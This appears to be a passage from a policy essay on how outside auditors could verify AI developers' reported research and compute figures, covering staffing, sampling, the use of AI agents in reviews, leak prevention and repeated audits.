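**Regulators don't have enough staff.** California's summaries go to an office that coordinates disaster response, which may have few people who could rate research tasks. Outside auditors can rate the tasks while a small public body inspects the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of companies listed in the US. Rating only a sample of tasks also keeps the work manageable. At half an hour each, 400 tasks take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work for one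 person.

Investigating what agents did takes a lot of reading. According to Mother Jones, METR and Redwood Research had to delegate much of their analysis of the Hugging Face attack to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An auditor who used agents to review usage records would therefore need people to check a sample of the agents' ratings, as the developer does.

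Researchers quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) warn that the science of evaluating AI systems is still weak, and that test results may not predict how a system behaves outside the test. Prediction is a smaller problem for audits of usage figures, because the auditor is checking what already happened.

**Auditors could leak secrets.** Company-issued devices, on-site work and contracts with penalties for disclosure reduce the risk. Companies considering a merger often use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where those secrets would be an unfair advantage. An AI auditor could also have two people examine the compute records while the rest of the team sees only their conclusions. Some precautions make the audit worse, though. If someone from the company sits in on every interview, an engineer may be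 less willing to mention that the official figures leave something out. Confidential channels for whistleblowers would partly make up for this.

Outsiders can't reproduce an auditor's conclusions, but the auditor can publish her rating rule, her sample size, how often she disagreed with the developer, and what she couldn't check, without revealing any of the tasks. At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive the full report and could inspect the audit.

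A second team could also repeat the audit. If each team had a 20% chance of approving a false figure, and their mistakes were independent, both would approve it only 4% of the time. But if both worked from the same incomplete list, they would probably make the same mistake. The second team would do better to start from the chip counts and the researchers' accounts of their work.
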